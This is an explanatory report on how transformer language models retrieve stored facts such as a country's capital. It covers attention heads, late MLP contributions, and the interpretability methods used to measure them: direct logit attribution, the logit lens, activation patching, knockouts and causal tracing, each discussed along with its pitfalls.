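# How transformer language models retrieve a rare fact: attention to the correct entity and the late feed-forward write

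## What it means for a model to retrieve a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After training on enough text, it will often complete "The capital of Finland is" with "Helsinki". The prompt doesn't contain that name, so the link between the country and the city must come from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Researchers call retrieving a fact from the weights factual recall, and those who work in mechanistic interpretability try to explain it by examining the network's internal parts.

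A fact of this sort has a subject (Finland), a relation (has capital) and an answer (Helsinki). *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) attaches two lists to each triple. For Germany and its capital, one list holds words that go with the subject, such as German, Rhine, BMW and Berlin. The other holds words that fit the relation, such as London, Rome, Canberra and Berlin. The correct answer, Berlin, is on both lists. A network that used only the subject might produce "German", and one that used only the relation might produce "Rome", so retrieval has to combine subject and relation in a single prediction.

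After "The capital of Finland is", Helsinki competes with other capitals and with words such as "a", "located" and "not", which are all far more common than any city name. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, tended to predict "safe" tokens such as "not" on prompts of this form unless the prompt also contained a worked example.

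### From prompt to score

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the GPT-2 family). It then looks up a vector for each token. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

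$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its feed-forward part, the MLP. A layer never overwrites the stream. It can only cancel earlier content by adding a vector that points the other way. The additive picture owes much to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and nearly everything that researchers measure about factual recall depends on it.

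In the prompt "The capital of Finland is", the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, "is". That vector begins with information about the word "is" and nothing about Finland. Only attention carries information between positions, so anything the last position receives about Finland or capitals must arrive through attention heads. Information also flows only from left to right, so the vector at "Finland" can include information from "capital", which comes earlier in this prompt. In "Finland has the capital city of", by contrast, the network has to build its representation of Finland before the relation appears.

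Each layer has several attention heads (GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers), and each head has two sets of weights. The query and key weights, called the QK circuit, determine where the head attends. They compare a vector from the current position with a vector from each available position and convert the match scores into attention weights that sum to one. The output and value weights, called the OV circuit, determine what the head writes. They transform the content of each attended position and add the result to the current position in proportion to the attention weight. The vector a head writes need not resemble the token it attends to, so the common description of heads as "copying" information is a little misleading.

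The MLP acts on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) gives an idealised account of how these steps could store a fact. When the vector encodes both "Michael" and "Jordan", the first matrix responds strongly to the combination. The nonlinear function removes weak, spurious responses. The second matrix then adds what training has associated with that combination, such as "plays basketball". On this account, the input only triggers the retrieval of content stored in the weights. Beckmann adds that the value and output weights of attention heads can store facts in the same way, although the heads of a typical model have about half as many parameters as its MLPs.

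An MLP at the last position can respond to Finland only if an attention head has already copied information about Finland to that position. In most designs, that head can be in the same layer as the MLP, because the MLP reads the residual stream after the layer's heads have written to it. In GPT-J, one of the two models that Geva and colleagues studied, a layer's heads and MLP run in parallel, so the head must be in an earlier layer.

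After the last layer $L$, the network normalises the vector at the last position, which mostly means rescaling it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. That matrix has one row, $u_y$, for every token $y$. The product is the token's logit, its raw score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z_y = u_y \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(x^{L}), \qquad p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

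The model retrieves Helsinki when the vector at the last position has a larger dot product with Helsinki's row than with any other token's row. Because that vector is the sum of what each component added, researchers can split a logit into each component's contribution, a method called direct logit attribution.

### Two meanings of "attention routes toward the answer"

Sometimes the prompt already contains an answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the example "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Some heads can attend to "London" and copy it forward, while others promote the memorised answer, Warsaw. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes the same competition in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, where some heads consistently promote the capital in the prompt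 and others promote the memorised one.

An attention head can attend only to words in the prompt, and "The capital of Finland is" does not contain "Helsinki". If a head helps the model retrieve the answer, it does so through what it writes. Attention heat maps show where a head attends but not what it writes.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, put the difference into a formula. The amount that a head adds to the logit of answer $y$ from source position $j$, while predicting at position $t$, is

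$$\phi_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j} \; u_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector that the head takes from position $j$, and $W_O$ the head's output matrix. In their illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki", a character in the text. The first head gives the phrase an attention weight of 0.30, but its output is orthogonal to the Yuki direction, so $\phi$ is about zero. The second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to Yuki's logit. Ranking by attention would therefore place the first head above the second, even though the first contributes almost nothing to Yuki's logit.

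Their task still differs from the Finland prompt because its answers depend on a passage in the prompt, and it seems to depend on different heads. When Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 top-ranked heads of Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, its score on questions about the passage (ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference answer) fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Its performance on questions that rely on stored knowledge, such as which country Paris belongs to, stayed at baseline. Those were easy questions about famous things, so the result is weak evidence about obscure facts. Still, it is enough reason not to assume that a head that finds answers in a document also recalls them from the weights.

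Even when the answer is absent, a head that attends to "Finland" may be doing different things. It may write directly toward Helsinki. Geva and colleagues found that upper-layer heads often encode mappings from subjects to their attributes. It may instead carry the name "Finland" to the last position and leave the conversion to a later layer, which is the main role that Lv and colleagues assign to two heads in GPT-2 small. Chughtai and colleagues also describe heads that attend to the relation words and raise many capitals at once, without favoring the correct one. Only the direct write toward Helsinki is routing toward the answer in the strict sense. Carrying "Finland" forward may be just as necessary, but it doesn't change Helsinki's logit by itself.

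### Raising the answer or lowering its rivals

This report uses "constructive retrieval", which is not an established term, to mean that a model reaches the correct answer by raising that answer's score. In suppression, the model's components instead lower the scores of competing answers.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) traced suppression to a single head of GPT-2 small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). Their opening example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. L10H7 attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war" without directly raising the logit of "war". Lv and colleagues found that in prompts about capitals, the same head mainly lowers the logit of the country's name. The country's name competes with the capital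 in these prompts because other heads have just moved it to the last position.

Attention patterns cannot distinguish the two mechanisms. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies one suppressing head in each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. From the last position, these heads attend heavily to the second mention of a repeated name, with mean weights of 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527 respectively, but their direct effects on that name's logit are negative, at −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27.

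Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so lowering every logit except Helsinki's by 2 has the same effect on them as raising Helsinki's by 2. Saying that a component raises Helsinki's own score therefore requires a baseline, and both Chughtai and colleagues and Lv and colleagues use the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Suppose Helsinki's logit is 5 and Stockholm's is 6, and a component either adds 2 to Helsinki's or subtracts 2 from Stockholm's. The logit difference, Helsinki's minus Stockholm's, goes from −1 to +1 either way, so a study that reports only this difference doesn't show which change occurred. Relative to the average over 50,000 tokens, Helsinki's logit rises by almost exactly 2 in the first case and by 0.00004 in the second.

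A model can use both promotion and suppression. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for lists, such as three cities in a given country. MLPs from the middle layers onward promoted all the candidate answers, including those already given. From about layer 28, both attention and MLPs suppressed the answers already given. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tests the two effects separately on prompts that contain "not", and finds that attention in the middle layers promotes the negated meaning but only weakly suppresses the positive answer.

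### What "rare" can mean

A token is rare if it seldom appears in text, an entity if it is seldom mentioned, and a fact if it is seldom stated. A rare entity can have a name made of common tokens, such as an obscure footballer called John Smith. A fact can be rare even when it connects two famous entities. For example, Stephen Hawking was born in Oxford, but most writing about him presumably pairs him with Cambridge.

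These kinds of rarity could strain different parts of the network. A rare token has to score higher than common words, which score well in almost any context. When a subject is seldom mentioned, the layers that process its name have little to retrieve. When a fact is seldom stated, the link between two names may be weak even if the model handles each name well. Helsinki is rare only as a token. The city is well known and often described as the capital of Finland, so the example shows how the mechanism works but doesn't test it on a hard case.

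The way researchers select prompts tends to exclude hard cases from the experiments. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the answer was among the ten highest logits. Both filters are sensible for studying successful recall, but they probably favour facts that appear often in the training text.

Tokenisation adds a further complication because many uncommon names have no token of their own. Geva and colleagues give "Wash" as a possible first piece of "Washington", and the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The network produces one token at a time, so most experiments score only the first piece of the answer. If a tokeniser split Helsinki into "Hel" and "sinki", the measured logit would belong to "Hel", which also begins Helena, the capital of Montana. The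 first piece of a rare name can therefore be a fairly common token. The network produces the remaining pieces in later passes, when its attention heads can attend to the start of the answer. Chughtai and colleagues limited the problem by choosing answers whose first token mostly identifies the whole answer, which again favours familiar names.

### The two-part account as claims

The account makes one claim about attention and one about MLPs. The attention claim is that heads writing to the last position raise the logit of the correct name, and by more than the logits of other names that fit the relation. For the Finland prompt, one can test this by projecting each head's output onto the unembedding rows for Helsinki, Stockholm and Oslo and comparing the results. One can also block the last position from attending to "Finland" and see whether Helsinki's probability falls. The claim fails in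 its strict form if the heads deliver only the word "Finland", raise the logits of all capitals equally, or favor Helsinki by lowering the logits of the other capitals.

The MLP claim is that one late layer then adds much more to the correct name's logit than the layers around it do, producing a late-layer spike. This can be tested by comparing each layer's contribution, then replacing the suspected layer's output with its output on "The capital of Norway is". If that layer writes the answer, the swap should lower Helsinki's logit and raise Oslo's. A contribution spread evenly over many layers would count against the claim, as would one equally large for every capital.

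If the heads and the late MLP form a single mechanism, the MLP's output should also depend on what the heads delivered, so blocking attention to "Finland" should shrink the MLP's contribution to "Helsinki". If it does not, the network has two separate routes to the same name. Showing that this account holds for rare names would require making all of these measurements in the same model, on prompts whose answers are rare by a stated definition, and comparing the results with those for common answers.

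## How to measure what each layer contributes to the answer

Both claims are about amounts: how much a head or an MLP adds to Helsinki's logit. Such amounts are easy to define, because the vector at the end of the network is a sum. Starting from the embedding $x^0$ of the last token and adding every layer's output gives

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m^{\ell}$$

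The final normalisation stands between this vector and the logits. In its RMS form, common in recent models, it divides the vector by $\rho$, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$. LayerNorm, the older form in GPT-2, also subtracts the average entry, but that step is linear and can go into the unembedding. With $w_y$ as the answer's unembedding row after multiplication by the gain, the logit is

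$$z_y = \frac{w_y \cdot x^{L}}{\rho} = \frac{w_y \cdot x^{0}}{\rho} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{w_y \cdot a^{\ell}}{\rho} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{w_y \cdot m^{\ell}}{\rho}$$

Each term on the right is one component's direct contribution, but $\rho$ depends on all the components at once, so direct logit attribution takes its value from the actual run and treats it as a constant. The terms then add up to the model's logit, apart from rounding and a fixed bias that some models add for each token.

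Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked this sum against the output of two models. The mean error was 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B (a nat is the natural-log unit of logit differences). *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, includes the same check in its tests. Passing this check shows only that the arithmetic is right, since any way of splitting the final vector would pass.

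The attention term splits further. Elhage and colleagues show that a layer's attention output equals the sum of its heads' separate outputs. With the normalisation included, the earlier formula for a single head's contribution becomes

$$c_{y,h,j}^{\ell} = \frac{\alpha_{h,j}^{\ell}\; w_y^{\top} W_{O,h}^{\ell}\, v_{h,j}^{\ell}}{\rho}$$

for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and source position $j$. An MLP's output splits in a similar way, into one vector per neuron multiplied by that neuron's activation.

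Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, derive the same split without the normalisation. When a system message conflicts with a user's request, they use the split to compute how much each passage adds to the next token's logit through each head. In the heads where the user's text dominates, they enlarge the system message's value vectors and shrink the user's. On one set of prompts, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system message from 6.8% to 83.5%, which is some evidence that the attributions track something that affects the output.

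Chughtai and colleagues warn that the split by source position can mislead in longer prompts, because models move information between tokens and may store it on intermediate ones. Even in "The capital of Finland is", a late head that attends to "is" may be reading information about Finland that an earlier head wrote there.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented for the Finland prompt. Each is a direct contribution, already divided by $\rho$, to the logit of the right answer, a rival capital or a common word.

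| Component | Helsinki | Stockholm | "a" | Helsinki minus Stockholm | Helsinki minus "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and early layers | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| Attention | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Late MLP | 6.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Final logit | 8.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The late MLP writes 6.0 of Helsinki's 8.4, or 71%, which would appear as a large late spike on a chart of contributions by layer. The MLP adds almost as much to Stockholm, so most of the spike is a boost to city names in general. Of the 1.3 by which Helsinki beats Stockholm, the MLP supplies 0.5 and attention supplies 0.8, so the spike alone doesn't show that the model produces the fact in this MLP.

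That boost still matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out that the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, so a lead of 1.3 makes Helsinki about 3.7 times as probable as Stockholm, whatever the other tokens' logits are. The embedding of "is" and the early layers favour "a" over Helsinki by 3.6. One should expect something like this because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, the direct path from the last token's embedding to the logits can only reflect which words tend to follow that token, and "a" often follows "is". The MLP's contribution of 4.0 reverses that preference. Without it, if nothing else changed, "a" would beat Helsinki by 4.5 to 2.4.

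So the same MLP has little effect on which capital the model picks, but a large effect on whether it picks a capital at all. Both comparisons are valid, but if a study reports only one, readers can easily mistake its result for a claim about the other.

### Other sources of misleading spikes

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends logit differences because they cancel contributions that promote both candidates. Chughtai and colleagues object that this leaves out part of how the model answers. Earlier work on the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" measured Mary's logit minus John's, which isolates how the model picks the right name but not how it works out that a name should come next. The result also depends on which rival of the same kind is chosen. If the invented MLP gave Oslo only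 3.0, it would add 3.0 to Helsinki's lead over Oslo but still only 0.5 to its lead over Stockholm. Chughtai and colleagues reduce this dependence by plotting the contribution to the right answer beside the mean for the five other relation-appropriate answers with the largest contributions.

Raw logits can also mislead because a layer that added 6.0 to every token's logit would produce a spike for Helsinki without affecting the prediction. Centring the logits by subtracting their average, the baseline introduced earlier, removes this spike. This is equivalent to subtracting the average unembedding row from the answer's row before taking the dot product. In the worked example, if the MLP adds 2.0 to the average token's logit, its centred contribution to Helsinki is 4.0. The difference between two tokens' logits doesn't need centring because, as *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) notes, any offset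 they share cancels out. Centring doesn't remove the boost to city names, because cities make up too little of the vocabulary to move the average much.

The length of the residual stream, which often grows with depth, is harder to deal with. When it does grow, a late layer has to write a longer vector than an early one to turn the stream by the same angle. Attribution divides both vectors by the same final $\rho$, so the longer one tends to get the larger bar. Contributions that rise steadily towards the end of the network may partly reflect this growth.

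In an extreme case, the last layer writes an exact copy of the vector already in the stream. This doubles the vector's length without changing its direction, and the final normalisation undoes the doubling, so every logit is the same as it would have been without the layer. Direct logit attribution still assigns the layer half of Helsinki's logit and half of every logit difference, so centring the logits or comparing Helsinki with a well-chosen rival does not correct the error.

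The source of the error is the decision to hold $\rho$ fixed. Once $\rho$ can vary, the logit's response to a small addition to the stream $r$ follows the gradient

$$\nabla_r z_y = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(w_y - \frac{w_y \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^{2}}\, r\right)$$

which is the answer's direction with the part parallel to the stream taken out. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, measured how much this matters in a video classifier. The parallel part made up 32–44% of the readout direction. A single gradient at the final state was not accurate enough either, because the layers' contributions are far from small: the median block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block by 97%. Their solution averages the gradient along the path from the stream before a block to the stream after it. For a whole block, this gives the normalised logit after the block minus the normalised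 logit before it, which is zero in the doubling case. The classifier is a state-space model, a different architecture from a transformer, so the percentages may not carry over to language models, but the algebra does.

The scale also varies between prompts. Chughtai and colleagues found that this shifts attributions slightly even when a head does the same thing each time. Anyone comparing prompts with rare and common answers would therefore need to check that a smaller contribution to the rare name comes from a weaker write and not just a longer final vector.

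### The last writer is not always the source

Suppose a head in a middle layer copies "Finland" to the last position, and a late MLP uses this to write "Helsinki". Attribution credits the whole write to the MLP and gives the head no credit for "Helsinki". The head may even appear to work against that answer, because it raises the logit of "Finland".

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, expresses the problem in a line of algebra. Leaving normalisation aside, let $a$ be a head's output and $R(a)$ everything that later layers compute, some of it in response to $a$. Then

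$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The first term is the head's direct effect. Its indirect effect is somewhere inside the second term, and attribution assigns it to the later components.

Gao and Gao show how large the gap can be, although their task is not factual recall. Their prompts list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after complaints, and the model has to label one more. In Qwen3-4B, they found "reader" heads in layers 21–29 that look up the matching labels and bring them to the last position. When they split the answer's lead of 0.68 nats by direct contribution, attention in layers 21–29 supplied only 0.14, attention in layers 30–35 supplied 0.66, and the late MLPs reduced the lead by 0.11.

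A chart of those numbers would place the answer in the last six layers. Gao and Gao then inserted into the original run the outputs of twenty readers from a matching prompt in which one sentence belonged to the other class. With rare words as labels, switching to the matching prompt shifted the answer's lead by −1.80 nats, and inserting only the twenty readers' outputs shifted it by −1.08 nats, or 60% as much. About a quarter of the readers' effect passed through the late attention heads, roughly 40% passed through the late MLPs, and the rest went directly to the logits.

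Models differ in how much of the readers' effect on the answer passes through later layers. In SmolLM3-3B, part of it did. In Llama-3.2-3B, freezing the inputs of the late layers did not reduce the effect at all, so the readers in that model seem to write directly to the logits. A late spike in one model therefore does not establish where another model writes the same answer.

Attribution can also make a component look important when it only cancels another component's output. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and heads clear space in the residual stream this way, by reading what another component wrote and writing its negative. If an early head adds 3 to Helsinki's logit and a later one subtracts it, attribution shows two large contributions of opposite sign, even though together they leave the prediction unchanged.

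### Reading the stream partway through

The logit lens works on the accumulated stream instead of on separate contributions. It stops the network after layer $\ell$ and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to whatever the stream holds at that point:

$$z_y^{(\ell)} = u_y \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(x^{\ell})$$

The result is a full set of logits, so we can see which token ranks first at layer 20, or where Helsinki ranks there. The change in logits across a layer differs from that layer's direct contribution, because the lens rescales the residual stream at every step.

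The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. In GPT-2, the early guesses were often wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", for example, an intermediate layer favoured "million". The guesses usually came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. In one exception, the text said "when people say plasma" and later repeated the phrase up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers.

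The lens alone cannot explain that delay. Information about "plasma" may not have reached the last position before then, or it may have been there in a form that the unembedding doesn't convert into the word. nostalgebraist illustrates the general problem with a thought experiment in which a network rotates its vectors at every layer and undoes the rotation at the end. Its predictions would be exactly the same, but the lens would show nonsense until the last step. In real networks, each layer only adds to the stream, which favors a common coordinate system but doesn't guarantee one.

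*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It adds that even where the lens seems to work, the same feature may be represented differently at different depths. The layer where a name first appears in the lens is therefore evidence of when the name becomes readable, but only weak evidence of when the model retrieved it. Lenses with different decoders can also give different layers for the same name.

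### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching changes a run, whereas attribution and the logit lens only observe one. It needs two prompts whose tokens line up, such as "The capital of Finland is" and "The capital of Norway is". The researcher runs both, saves their activations, and then runs one again with a chosen activation replaced by its counterpart from the other. Everything downstream responds to the replacement, so the result includes indirect effects. A head that only carries "Finland" forward can now show up as important.

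A common score is the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

For example, again with invented values, the logit difference between Helsinki and Oslo might be +4 on the Finland prompt and −4 on the Norway prompt. If inserting the Finland run's late MLP output into the Norway run raises the difference to −1, the recovery is 3/8, or about 38%. Recoveries for different components need not add up to 100%, because the same information can count toward both a head and the MLP that acts on its output.

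The direction of the swap determines what it tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising from noising. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean one is necessary. If either of two heads could supply "Finland" alone, denoising either one would restore the answer, but noising only one would not break it. If the model needed both heads, noising either would break the answer, but denoising only one might have no effect.

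Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, used patching to trace what shaped the attention weights, which direct attribution takes as given. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on examples in the prompt. In models that learned both tasks together, attribution showed that the second layer's attention wrote the answers. Patching showed that restoring the input to that attention's keys was enough to recover both tasks. Keys help determine where heads attend, so the information about which task to perform affected the answer by changing which position the heads attended to.

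Every patching result depends on the pair of prompts. If one prompt asks for the capital of Finland and the other for the capital of Norway, a component that boosts all capitals equally writes the same output in both runs, so swapping that output changes nothing. Most of the late MLP's contribution of 6.0 in the worked example would not show up in such an experiment. Detecting it would require a prompt with a different relation, such as "The currency of Finland is".

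The choice of metric can also change how much each layer appears to contribute. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched groups of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL during factual recall. Its ratio for the relative effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 with probability as the metric and 1.22 with logit difference. When the corruption was random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives a reason to distrust probability here. Most patching effects add up roughly linearly in logits, but probability depends on logits exponentially, so it exaggerates changes near a threshold.

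### Knocking parts out, and the parts that compensate

In a knockout, the researcher removes a component's output, or blocks one position from attending to another, and measures how much worse the model performs. Removing the output of a head or an MLP means replacing it with something else, such as a vector of zeros, the component's average output, or its output on another prompt.

The choice of replacement values can determine the result. Gao and Gao tested whether 67 heads they had identified, together with the late MLPs, were enough to produce the answer. They replaced the output of every other head at the last position. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the answer's lead on prompts with rare-word labels fell from +1.13 nats to −0.79. Keeping a random set of heads gave −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82. The replacements had pushed the residual stream so far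 from its normal range that the test could no longer distinguish good sets from bad ones. With averages over closely matched prompts and a slightly larger set of 79 heads, the circuit kept about 60% of the lead and clearly beat random sets.

Even a well-chosen replacement can understate a component's role, because other components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this in factual recall. The paper replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured every layer's direct effect again. A later attention layer often contributed more, making up part of the loss. In the worked example, if removing attention's 2.0 caused another component to add 1.5, Helsinki's logit would fall by only 0.5, and a researcher looking at the knockout alone would conclude that attention barely mattered.

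Some of the compensation comes from the normalisation scale $\rho$ rather than from a backup component. Removing a head's output can shorten the final vector, which lowers $\rho$ and magnifies everything that remains. Suppose the components sum to a logit difference of 10 and $\rho$ is 2, so the normalised difference is 5.0. Removing a head that supplied 1 leaves 9, but if $\rho$ falls to 1.7, the normalised difference rises to 5.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that in Pythia-160M, setting the output of head L11H10 to zero can increase the logit difference even though the head's direct effect is positive. Only the change in $\rho$ can be responsible for that increase.

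Removing heads one at a time can also miss a function that many of them share. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao tested 288 heads individually, and none changed the answer's lead by more than 0.12 nats. Jointly removing the 20 heads that ranked highest as readers in this test lowered the lead by 0.56 nats on fresh prompts, while removing 20 random heads did not lower it.

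## Where in the network the fact is looked up

To complete "The capital of Finland is", the model has to use the name Finland to look up a fact about the country. It could do this at the word "Finland", before any information about the country reaches the last position, or at the last position, after an attention head has brought the name there. Most of the causal evidence suggests that the lookup happens at the subject's position, well before the final layers. It is less clear which layers are responsible and whether MLPs or attention contribute more.

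### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a kind of denoising that needs only one prompt. To make the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model mostly loses the answer, and then restores a single activation to its normal value. The indirect effect of that activation on the answer $o$ is the probability it brings back:

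$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points at layer 15. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They also found large effects at the last token position in the late layers, but any method would find those because the prediction is made there.

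The subject's last token is a plausible place for a lookup because it is the first position that can attend to the whole name. In a second test, called severing, Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject and then held the later MLPs at that position to their noisy outputs. Restoring a lower-layer state then did little to recover the correct answer. Holding attention to its noisy outputs instead reduced the recovery less. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token recall the fact.

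A large indirect effect shows that an activation carries information the model uses, but weights in other layers may also hold the fact. Geva and colleagues note that Hase and others (2023) could change a fact by editing weights outside the layers that localisation methods had identified.

### Enrichment, transfer and extraction

Causal tracing finds useful states but shows little about how their contents reach the last position. Geva and colleagues studied that route in the same 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 prompts per model from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of facts.

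The main tool, attention knockout, stops the last position from attending to chosen words over nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the last position seems to receive information about the relation before it receives information about the subject, Finland.

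Part of the drop occurs because these models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When attention to the first token was left intact, blocking the subject caused a drop of up to 40% instead of 60%. The two peaks stayed in the same order.

Geva and colleagues examined what information the subject's position holds by the time the last position reads it. They applied the logit lens at the subject's position and counted how many of the 50 top-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, layer 25 of GPT-2 gave tokens such as "Jr" and "senior", while layer 35 gave "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers". The share of related tokens rose with depth to nearly 50%. The averaged embeddings of the name's tokens scored only 4.1% in GPT-2, so the layers must add most of this information.

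One experiment zeroed the updates to the subject's last token over ten consecutive layers at a time to find which layers bring up tokens related to the subject. Removing early MLP updates reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while removing attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. This stage, called subject enrichment, brings up many things associated with the subject, and the answer need not stand out among them.

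The model still has to pick one attribute. Geva and colleagues counted an "extraction event" whenever the output of an attention layer at the last position, projected onto the vocabulary, ranked the model's final answer first. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts and 76.7% of GPT-J's, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP outputs. At the moment of extraction in GPT-2, the answer's average rank in the subject's own representation was 999.5, so attention did more than copy a word that already ranked first. Extraction also depended on enrichment of the subject's representation, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when attention received the representation from an early layer instead.

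In the resulting account, early MLPs first add related information to the subject's representation, information about the relation then moves to the last position, and attention finally extracts the attribute that fits the relation. For the Finland prompt, the early layers would add general information about Finland at the "Finland" position, and later attention would select the capital.

I trust the order of these steps more than the split between attention and MLPs in the last one. An extraction event requires the answer to rank first in a layer's output, so an MLP that adds a lot to Helsinki's logit but even more to another token's would not count. The 31.3% is therefore a poor measure of how much late MLPs add to the answer's score.

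### Athletes and their sports

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked much more closely at one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They used the open model Pythia 2.8B and 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. Each prompt contained an example about golf, followed by the athlete's name. A single piece of a name rarely identifies the sport, so the network has to combine the pieces before it can look up the sport.

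Working backwards from the output, the team found that a few attention heads in the later layers pushed the prediction at the last position toward the correct sport. These heads mostly attended to the final token of the athlete's name. The team then replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout built from one head's weights and the unembedding rows of the three sports. The readout, applied to the residual stream at the final name token, chose the right sport for 98% of the athletes. The original model scored 100% because the team had kept only athletes for whom it gave the correct sport more than 50% probability.

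The same readout identified the athlete's sport with about 90% accuracy by layer 6, and its accuracy had largely levelled off by layer 8. It still worked, with slightly lower accuracy, when the input was only the athlete's name, with no question about sport. The network apparently looks up an athlete's sport whenever it processes the name, which fits the idea that enrichment happens before the prompt specifies which attribute is needed.

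To separate combining the name from looking up the sport, the team next replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, so the MLPs could use only what the first two layers had gathered at the final name token. Accuracy dropped only slightly. With this change and the name-only prompts, the simplified network reached 94% accuracy if it kept enough MLP layers, and 85% if it stopped at layer 6. On this account, attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the name, MLPs 2 to 6 look up the sport, and later attention heads read it out.

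The team chose layer 6 as the boundary partly for convenience. They say they could have ended the lookup almost anywhere from layer 4 to layer 15, because each extra layer made the simplified network a little more faithful. The task is also not a demanding test of retrieving rare answers, since the answers are common words and a random guess would be right about a third of the time. Because the selection could have let in some lucky guesses, the team required a probability above 50%. Still, this is stronger evidence for a lookup at the subject than causal tracing alone provides, because the parts the team kept can do most of the task when the rest is removed.

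### Other model families

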